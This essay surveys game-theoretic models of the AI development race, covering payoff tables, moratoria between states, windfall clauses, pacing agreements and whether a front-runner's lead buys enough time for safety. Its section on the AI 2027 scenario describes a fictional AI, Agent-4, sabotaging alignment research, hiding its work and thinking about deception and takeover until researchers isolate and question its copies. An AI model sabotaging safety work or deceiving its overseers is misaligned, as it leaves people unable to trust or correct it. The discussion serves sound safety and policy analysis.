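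Both of these models assume that teams calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread through the population. In its simulations, developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then match their rival's last move.

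An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race, the final prize is far larger than anything the developers earn along the way, so their average payoffs per round, as multiples of the prize a safe winner would earn per round, are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You are safe** | ½ | 0 |
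| **You are unsafe** | (1 − p) × v | (1 − p) × v ÷ 2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is how many times as fast a developer becomes by skipping precautions. But safe development tends to spread only if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If *v* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they become unsafe anyway. Having more than two developers in each race widens this range, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

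The 78% upper limit depends on the harsh assumption that a safe developer gets no prize even when its unsafe rival suffers a setback. If the safe developer collected the prize in those cases, the limit would fall to about 54%. Developing safely would then be the better strategy more often, but careless development would still spread under a wide range of conditions.

In a long race, where the final prize is far away, developers care more about steady profits, and Han and colleagues find that safe strategies usually take over. They even conclude that regulators should encourage developers to be bolder when the risk is low. A fast takeoff with one winner would be a short race, in which rivalry does the most damage.

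How often developers behave unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. Little changed when every developer had the same number of connections. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions. This suggests regulators could achieve a lot by influencing a few well-connected companies. The finding is less reassuring for the race to superintelligence, because the handful of companies in it all compete directly with one another.

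People playing a version of this race paid little attention to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

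In an experimental game, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. A setback from a risky move affected only the player who made it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a danger to everyone. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did.

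### The prize and the shared danger

Rivalry reduces safety because each developer wants to win the prize and ignores most of the danger that its haste creates for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes using a model in which three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability.

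In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe when the companies race. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The companies hurry both because they compete for a prize and because they ignore the danger to one another. Removing only the competition for the prize eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk, but the prize's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference. That share falls to 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%.

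Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. The model is therefore not evidence that companies are really racing this hard. It is more useful for comparing remedies. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the modeled risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would still be racing. Gan likewise expects September's White House accord to leave the pace unchanged, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

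Gan also finds that the race would slow to the common-rule pace if every company immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. Nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In Scott Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, publication has nearly the opposite effect, letting the most careless person set the pace. The two conclusions are compatible because Gan's companies all publish and fear the catastrophe, whereas Dr. Amoral only downloads and isn't afraid. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

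### Sharing the prize

If the prize causes much of the haste, then sharing it should make the race safer. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the basic race. Say that the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. Let *d* stand for how much of the money's value is lost, from a developer's point of view, when it goes to good causes instead of to the developer itself. The race then proceeds as if enmity were:

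e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)

In the earlier example, the front-runner had a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, and ran an 80% risk of disaster. If each developer values a donation 80% as much as keeping the money (*d* = 0.2) and they promise to give away five-sixths of the prize, the enmity falls from 1 to 0.2 and the front-runner can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.83, even though it gives most of the prize away, and the laggard's rises from 0 to about 0.67.

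Developers have more reason to sign a promise to donate when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. Bova and colleagues also find that a developer who has signed will rarely want to leave after learning its position in the race. A front-runner might want to renegotiate for a smaller donation, but would usually still prefer the original promise to no promise.

The clause's main weakness is enforcement. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the losers have to believe that the winner will pay. A company that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore the courts. If the winner gains lasting power over everyone else, as the first premise of the racing argument claims, the promise is most needed but also least reliable. The clause also works only for a prize that can be divided, and a share of the profits will not reassure a government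 that fears domination by a rival.

### Testing the assumptions

In the basic race, each team chooses its safety level once, but real developers can wait and see. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the risky technology while still behind, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Such a rival may therefore be more dangerous when it is a few months behind than when it has caught up, whereas in the basic race a smaller lead always means less safety.

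In the same model, safety research can backfire. To use invented figures, suppose a state can choose between a powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster and a weaker one with a 5% chance, and it considers 30% too risky. Researchers then reduce the 30% to 15%. If the state switches to the powerful system as a result, the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. This problem arises only when rivals aren't already using their most dangerous systems. In an all-out race they would be, so making those systems safer would reduce the risk.

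Rivals can also respond to each other's restraint during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and they sometimes both choose to pause when neither is ahead.

The assumption that only the winner matters is also doubtful. A laggard's system could escape or cause an accident during testing, long before anyone had won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the protection. At full enmity, if both states' precautions count equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's precautions count. The loser also tends to be the less capable state, which usually takes fewer precautions.

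However, one team's safety work can also make its rivals' systems safer. In the basic race model, a team's precautions protect only its own system. In Katja Grace's model, they also partly protect the rival's, which is why the careful developer could accept losing the race. Publishing safety methods may therefore do more good than trying to stay ahead, if rivals use them.

The third assumption is that every bit of safety slows a team down, at a constant rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. Both teams will then have at least that much, because dropping it would gain them nothing. A front-runner with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity can use its lead to add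 another 0.2, which raises its safety to 0.5 and lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. But the methods that make today's models useful may not be the ones that would keep a superintelligence under control, and the remaining 0.5 of safety could be the part that slows a team down most.

Finally, the basic race model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, and it leaves out everyone else. A team that accepts an 80% risk weighs its own loss against its own prize, and the billions of people who would share the loss have no say. Counting their losses would make the recommended level of safety much higher, but it wouldn't change what the teams do.

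The competitors may also differ in how much they fear disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding one than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it races against an autocracy than when it races against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting. This supports part of premise 4, that a careless rival makes a careful state less careful. But the careful state doesn't necessarily become as careless as its rival, so it can still matter which of them wins.

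## When would self-interested rivals choose to slow down?

In more recent models, unlike in the basic race, rivals can choose whether to pause, how fast to work or when to launch. In some of these models, both sides slow down purely out of self-interest.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would welcome a slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks are consistent with two quite different games.

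### Would you stop if your rival stopped?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to pause is then unreliable unless someone can punish cheating. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a game of this kind.

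| | If your rival pauses | If your rival races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | You race | You race | Both race, and both prefer this to a joint pause |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | You race | You race | Both race, though both would prefer a joint pause |
| **Assurance game** | You pause | You race | Both pause, or both race |
| **Harmony** | You pause | You pause | Both pause |

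Fernández Domingos and Han note that each round of their experimental race was a deadlock, because two unsafe players earned 2 points each and two safe players earned 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players earned more than two unsafe ones only if the maximum chance of a setback was above about 13%. In the version with a 10% maximum, the pair therefore did best when both players hurried.

### A moratorium between two states

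*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner's system escapes control, both get −*C*.

The winning state has a 15% chance of causing this catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The chance of winning follows the same formula as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with σ (sigma) equal to 1 ÷ decisiveness, so luck matters more when σ is higher.

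Neither side gains by breaking a mutual moratorium if this condition is true for both of them:

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × P − 1

Here *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. *P* is higher for the laggard, so the laggard has more to gain by cheating.

Take a front-runner with a lead of 0.2, a *W* of 1 and a σ of 0.1. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning. If it secretly races, its chance rises to 38%. Its average payoffs are:

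| | Laggard keeps the moratorium | Laggard breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **C = 5** | 0.12 | 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5) = 0.04 |
| **C = 2** | 0.12 | 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.21 |

The moratorium holds when *C* is above about 3.6, so it holds at 5 and fails at 2. When *C* is 2, the laggard races but the front-runner still prefers to pause, because it would rather accept a smaller chance of winning than add its own 15% risk.

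Because the loser gets 0 here, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than being dominated by the rival. If the laggard considers the two equally bad, its *C* is 0 and no moratorium of this kind can hold. A government that considers extinction far worse than foreign domination might easily have a *C* above 3.6.

The size of the lead has two opposite effects. With *W* and σ unchanged, these are the values of *C* at which each state pauses:

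| Lead | Laggard pauses if the front-runner does | Front-runner pauses even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Any value |

Two equal states can keep a moratorium at a lower *C* than unequal states can, but they also need more trust in each other. If *C* is 5, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is still 5, trust isn't necessary, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best by pausing too.

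In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach a similar conclusion about close rivals with a different argument. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners side by side should agree to cancel the race. This argument assumes that both runners fear losing more than they want the prize. It also assumes that they can cancel the race, but two runners who can't trust each other will both keep running.

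When the states pause in the model, one of them still wins, safely, so a pause isn't quite a moratorium. If all building stopped, a state that broke the agreement would have no competitor and would be sure to win, with an average payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both states valued the present balance of power at 0.5, each would keep the agreement when *C* was above about 2.3, whether it was ahead or behind. A full halt would therefore be easier for a distant laggard to accept than the model's pause, but harder for a front-runner.

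The results also depend on the 15% risk assigned to racing, which Roussel and colleagues chose after consulting surveys of AI researchers. For two equal states, lowering that risk to 5% raises the necessary *C* from 1.6 to 2.9. At 50%, the moratorium holds even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat. Doubling σ to 0.2 or reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the necessary *C* to about 0.8. The parameter σ measures luck, because one state always wins in the equations, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

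Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite expert letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence about *C*, since a government can found an institute without being willing to give up a race. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

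### Launching at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Two states are developing AGI and each must decide when to launch it. The chance that it is safe grows with the time *t* spent on safety research:

chance of safety = 1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.32 a year, five years of research make the system about 80% safe and ten years make it 96% safe. A successful launch gives the first state a prize worth *V* and the other nothing. If the launch fails, each state loses *D*. The first state also pays a launch cost of *I*.

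With invented values of 10 for *V*, 50 for *D* and 1 for *I*, launching after five years has an average payoff of:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3

A state that lets its rival launch first gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so its average payoff is −10. Its average payoff from launching is −3, so it would rather launch. The risk of disaster reduces the average payoff by 10 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice, and neither would doubling *D*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

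The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state will launch to avoid coming second, even though launching is worse than having no AGI. In this example it runs from 1.25 to 13.75. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 26.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged. Five more years of safety research would turn the loss of 3 into a gain of about 6.6, but each state fears that its rival won't wait.

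That fear carries the whole argument. Tan compares launching first with being second, and leaves out the case in which nobody launches. If that case is worth 0, and each state has an even chance of being first when both try to launch, the payoffs are:

| | Your rival waits | Your rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | −10 |
| **You launch** | −3 | −6.5 |

This is an assurance game, in which each state does best to wait if its rival waits. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because Tan defines it as the range where launching has a negative value. A larger *D* therefore widens the range in which two states that trust each other would both wait. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, won't slow the race. But if an accident convinced both states that *D* was larger, and they trusted each other, it could make mutual waiting stable where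 it hadn't been before.

Tan anticipates part of this objection. Using a RAND Corporation model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before a race starts, whereas his own begins with the rival already accelerating. The difference is real, but a rival that is accelerating now might still stop if it saw the other side stop. Tan accepts that a state would wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival couldn't launch for a long time, but he expects the waiting to end in a sprint when one of them gets close.

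The "Saviour's Trap" arises when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. It then gains something extra by going first:

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

If a state thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 70%, this "saviour premium" is 5 in the example, which is more than the launch cost. The state would therefore rather launch a commercially worthless AGI than let its rival go first. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Each state may also believe it is the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong.

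The trap makes precise premise 3 of the "best case looks like worst case" argument, that a careful developer badly wants to win. The trap also depends on what the rival will do. At a prize of 10, launching still loses 3 on average, so a state that thinks itself safer than its rival would do better to wait if the rival would wait too. A state that thought its rival was safer would be more reluctant to launch. If it put its own safety at 70% and its rival's at 80%, it would launch only for a prize above 8.6, rather than above 1.25.

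Companies can also keep racing when reaching AGI has a negative average value, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the paper's model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The average value is positive with few companies but becomes negative above a critical number. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

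Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its work on speed. Above the critical number of companies, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few companies.

### Three reasons for companies to hurry

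Gan also uses the model of three racing companies to work out how much danger a company must avoid to make another month of delay worthwhile. A racing company accepts the delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points:

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard required per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 points |
| Shared hazard: each company counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.5 points |
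| Contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 points |

If the companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint profits, only the 0.25 would remain. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%, or to 4% if each company also used a quarter of its computing power for safety.

The contest outweighs the other reasons in the table partly because Gan assumed a level of haste and attributed to the contest whatever the first two reasons couldn't explain. If companies are racing less hard than he assumed, the 7.5 is too high.

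The two causes also strengthen each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize, and every other reason to hurry, three times as much weight relative to that danger. A policy that addressed only one cause would therefore still reduce the risk a good deal. Removing the contest alone reduces it to 12%, and making each company count all the danger it adds, with the contest still in place, reduces it to 33%.

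In this model, a company that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. That is far from winner-take-all, but even this modest advantage makes the race very dangerous, with a risk of 75%. Halving the effect of a head start lowers the risk to 49%.

Gan's companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. At the common pace, any one of them would gain by speeding up, so a voluntary promise would not hold. If one company slows to the common pace alone, the others only cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that if a company can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too and everyone can benefit. In Gan's model with three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only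 if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it.

### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so a company that cheats never faces retaliation, which is a large part of why restraint fails. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits.

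Say that a year of work at full speed raises a company's profits by about 40% and lowers its rival's by about 20%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies slow to the speed of safety, each gives up 20 points of growth a year but avoids 10 points of damage from its rival, so the net cost is 10 points. A company that slows alone loses the full 20. If racing carries a constant yearly hazard, there are three possibilities:

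- **Below 10%:** the companies race, and permanent pacing isn't stable.
- **Between 10% and 20%:** pacing and racing are both stable.
- **Above 20%:** pacing is stable, and permanent racing isn't.

The two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research relative to full speed, α is a company's gain from its own progress, and β is the damage it suffers from its rival's. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because a company then gives up less progress by slowing to the speed of safety research. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would be 4% and 8%.

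In the middle range, two companies that start level can keep to the slower pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. If one is ahead, a careful front-runner in this model slows or pauses until the other catches up, giving up its lead to end the race, whereas supporters of a fast win want it to protect that lead. It may also be too late for pacing. If capability is already far enough ahead of safety, the companies prefer to keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime.

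Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a model for months before its rival sees it, a cheat can build up a lead before the rival responds. With the figures above and future profits discounted at 25% a year, the longest delay that still allows pacing is:

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
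| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

Companies now keep models private for months rather than years. On these numbers, a delay of months would decide the outcome only if the danger were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In that case, outside evaluators could make a large difference by reporting on models before release.

In the companion model, *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart, and only further development is dangerous. When the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both do stop, but often late. In one example, companies stop once the cumulative risk of disaster reaches about 22% if they split the market evenly regardless of what they build. If market share depends on who is ahead, they may not stop until the risk reaches 78%.

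If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing can become stable, which makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If this suspicion is strong, both companies race until disaster. If it is moderate, they might stop at once or race forever. If it is weak, they almost always stop.

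Better monitoring can make companies less likely to stop in the moderate case. A company that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has less reason to stop first, because it can keep earning while it waits for confirmation. If both reason this way, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then follow almost immediately. This problem depends on stopping being permanent. A reversible pause is less risky because the company that stops first can resume if its rival doesn't follow.

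### What the results depend on

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different assumptions about the prize, the rivals and what each can see.

| | Large prize for the winner | Equal rivals | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier | Not needed | Each state knows the lead |
| Tan | Essential. The suicide region disappears if the prize is shared equally | Both must be equally safe for the cancellation | Not in the equations |
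| Gan | Important, but a modest advantage is enough | Assumed | Immediate publication of all findings ends the race |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Not needed. Each advance raises profits | Either company may start ahead | Makes pacing harder |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not needed, but it delays stopping | Assumed | Can make endless racing stable |

Only Tan's most extreme result depends on a strict winner-take-all prize. Giving the loser a small share shrinks his suicide region but does not eliminate it. In the example above, with *D* at 50, the loser would need about 48% of the prize before the states waited as long as their joint interests required. Tan's other remedy is a deposit of twice *D*, which a state forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. He admits that nobody could post a deposit that large against extinction, but thinks a smaller one would still help.

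Equality between rivals matters mainly because it affects how much trust they need to slow down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equally matched states need more trust, whereas a front-runner with a comfortable lead may pause without any. Real rivals may also differ in ways that none of these tables show. If one government regards extinction as much worse than defeat and the other doesn't, the first is in an assurance game and the second is in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will then break the agreement, however much the first trusts it.

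### Which game is the real race?

The AI race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma when racing seems fairly safe, when the winner's prize is large, or when a cheat can get far ahead before anyone notices. It becomes an assurance game when both sides think racing is dangerous enough and can respond to each other in time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal superpowers that accept a 15% risk are in an assurance game for every *C* from 1.6 to 8.9. This wide range probably covers the views of many people who fear both extinction and foreign domination but fear extinction more. Commercial rivals are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, since each month of progress earns money and each company bears only part of the danger.

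The race itself doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because both games can produce one. Public calls for restraint don't show it either, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like all its rivals to pause and would support rules that forced them to. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita making this point about companies that ask for regulation. Hassabis spoke about a pause he would advocate, but he didn't say whether Google would keep to it if it could secretly continue.

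The best test would be what a developer does once it is confident its rivals have stopped. If it carries on at full speed, it was in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If it stops without any threat of punishment, it was in an assurance game or would have stopped whatever its rivals did. Nobody has run this test. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't count, because its rivals hadn't paused.

Smaller steps could provide some evidence of whether each developer prefers to stop when the others do. One developer could slow down by an amount that others can check, offer to stay slow if they match it, and speed up again if they don't. Partial matching would be weak evidence, since even the companies in Gan's prisoner's dilemma slow down somewhat when one of them does. Full matching would be much stronger evidence if it lasted after the developers had good opportunities to cheat.

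Developers' reactions to bad news can also help show which game they are in. If a serious accident convinced them all that the danger was greater, those in an assurance game would become more willing to pause together and would mostly ask for proof that the others had stopped. Those still in a prisoner's dilemma might sign the same agreement, but it would hold only if cheating would hurt them more than it helped them.

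## How much safety can a lead buy?

A front-runner can slow down for as long as its lead lasts, even if it can't count on its rivals to do the same. Many people who want a careful developer to win expect it to hurry while its systems are still fairly harmless, then use the months it has gained to make the dangerous ones safe.

### Spending a lead

The front-runner stops development, or slows it sharply, shortly before its systems become too capable to control. It studies its existing models for hidden goals and deception. It changes its training to fix what it finds, checks that the fix worked, and resumes before the nearest rival reaches the same level.

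Suppose the rival would need *L* months at its normal speed to reach the front-runner's present level. If the front-runner now moves at a fraction *f* of that speed and the rival at a fraction *r*, the lead lasts:

L ÷ (r − f) months

A six-month lead therefore allows a complete stop of six months, or a year at half speed, before the rival catches up. The lead lasts longer if something also slows the rival. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by about 25%. At that rate, a six-month lead would allow an eight-month stop.

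A laggard may also slow down because it has less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies steal American algorithms and models, and also "distill" American models by training their own on the outputs. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new advances to copy. But they could still copy what American companies had already built, so having less to copy would do more to stop them from overtaking than from catching up.

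### How the lead runs out in *AI 2027*

The scenario's two endings show what using a short lead for safety might involve. By September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that speeds up its algorithmic progress about 50-fold. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers discover that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

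In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the isolated copies. The copies contradict one another, which convinces the company's leaders that Agent-4 has been hiding its research, and they shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can now see what is wrong with it, and by January 2028 they have an aligned successor about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

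That takes about three months, and OpenBrain had a two-month lead. By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the President has used emergency powers to shut down the projects of five other American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. In this story, the lead gives OpenBrain enough time for only the first part of the safety work, and it can do the rest because of the government's power over its domestic rivals.

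In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and continues, and its lead grows to three months. China's leader, now frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. They had thought their earlier two-month lead was too short to use for safety work, but now that it is longer, they think it is too valuable to give up. This is fiction, but it illustrates a real weakness in the plan, which is that a longer lead adds no safety if the people who hold it always find a reason to keep it.

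Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, has become less confident that companies would stop. He told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that three years earlier he had believed their talk of slowing down and turning to alignment research when the time came. He now put more of his hope in government, though not much.

### What the front-runner has to get right

A developer that wants to use some of its lead without losing it has to know how long the lead is. In the announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, Dario Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap with China could reach nine months. Raschka's comparison of released models put it at 93 days. If an American company stopped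 for six months, it would still be six months ahead of Chinese models by the longest of these estimates, but by the shortest it would lose that lead about halfway through.

The leader also has to stop at the right moment. If it stops too early, it spends its lead studying models that are too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. Amodei thinks this would have happened with a pause in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

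Stopping too late means running dangerous systems before the safety work is done. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses waiting to pause until AI systems are capable enough for people to hand the safety work over to them. This probably brings a substantial risk of AI takeover before the pause. A developer could instead stop when it might be unable to control anything smarter. The roadmap still favours accepting some risk in the earlier stages to leave more of the lead for making the handover safe.

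There may be no clear warning at the right moment. Scott Alexander told Patel that people would once have taken an AI lying to them as proof that misalignment was a serious problem. AI systems now lie often, and people dismiss it as a side effect of training. He expects people to explain away later failures the same way, one at a time.

Finally, the front-runner has to keep its model weights secure. *AI 2027* warned that no American project was on track to be safe from theft by a foreign government by 2027, and in its scenario China steals OpenBrain's best model early that year. Theft does more harm when the front-runner has stopped development, because the thief can keep going.

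### How much time does alignment need?

Even a secure, well-timed lead helps only if researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. In November, Amodei added that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. Since the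 American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

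The disagreement is about how fast safety work reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that building superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of losing control:

| Time spent on safety | Risk if it halves every six months | Risk if it falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 14% | 19.5% |
| 1 year | 5% | 18% |
| 2 years | 1.3% | 16% |
| 10 years | Almost 0 | 7% |

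Amodei's view resembles the middle column and Lifland's the right one. Nobody has measured the real rate, but even Amodei's estimate suggests that a developer can't rely on its own lead. He wants an extra year or two, and he says American companies are a few months ahead of one another and 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He expects to get the time from coordinated pacing, which he says would let developers keep their commercial advantage and America keep its lead.

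AI labour could make a short stop more productive. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people do, so they could do an enormous amount of alignment research in three months. But people would have to trust the results, and they suspect Agent-4 of sabotage. Alexander told Patel he had no idea whether AI would produce a working alignment method before people lost control of the AI. He put the chance of doom at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%.

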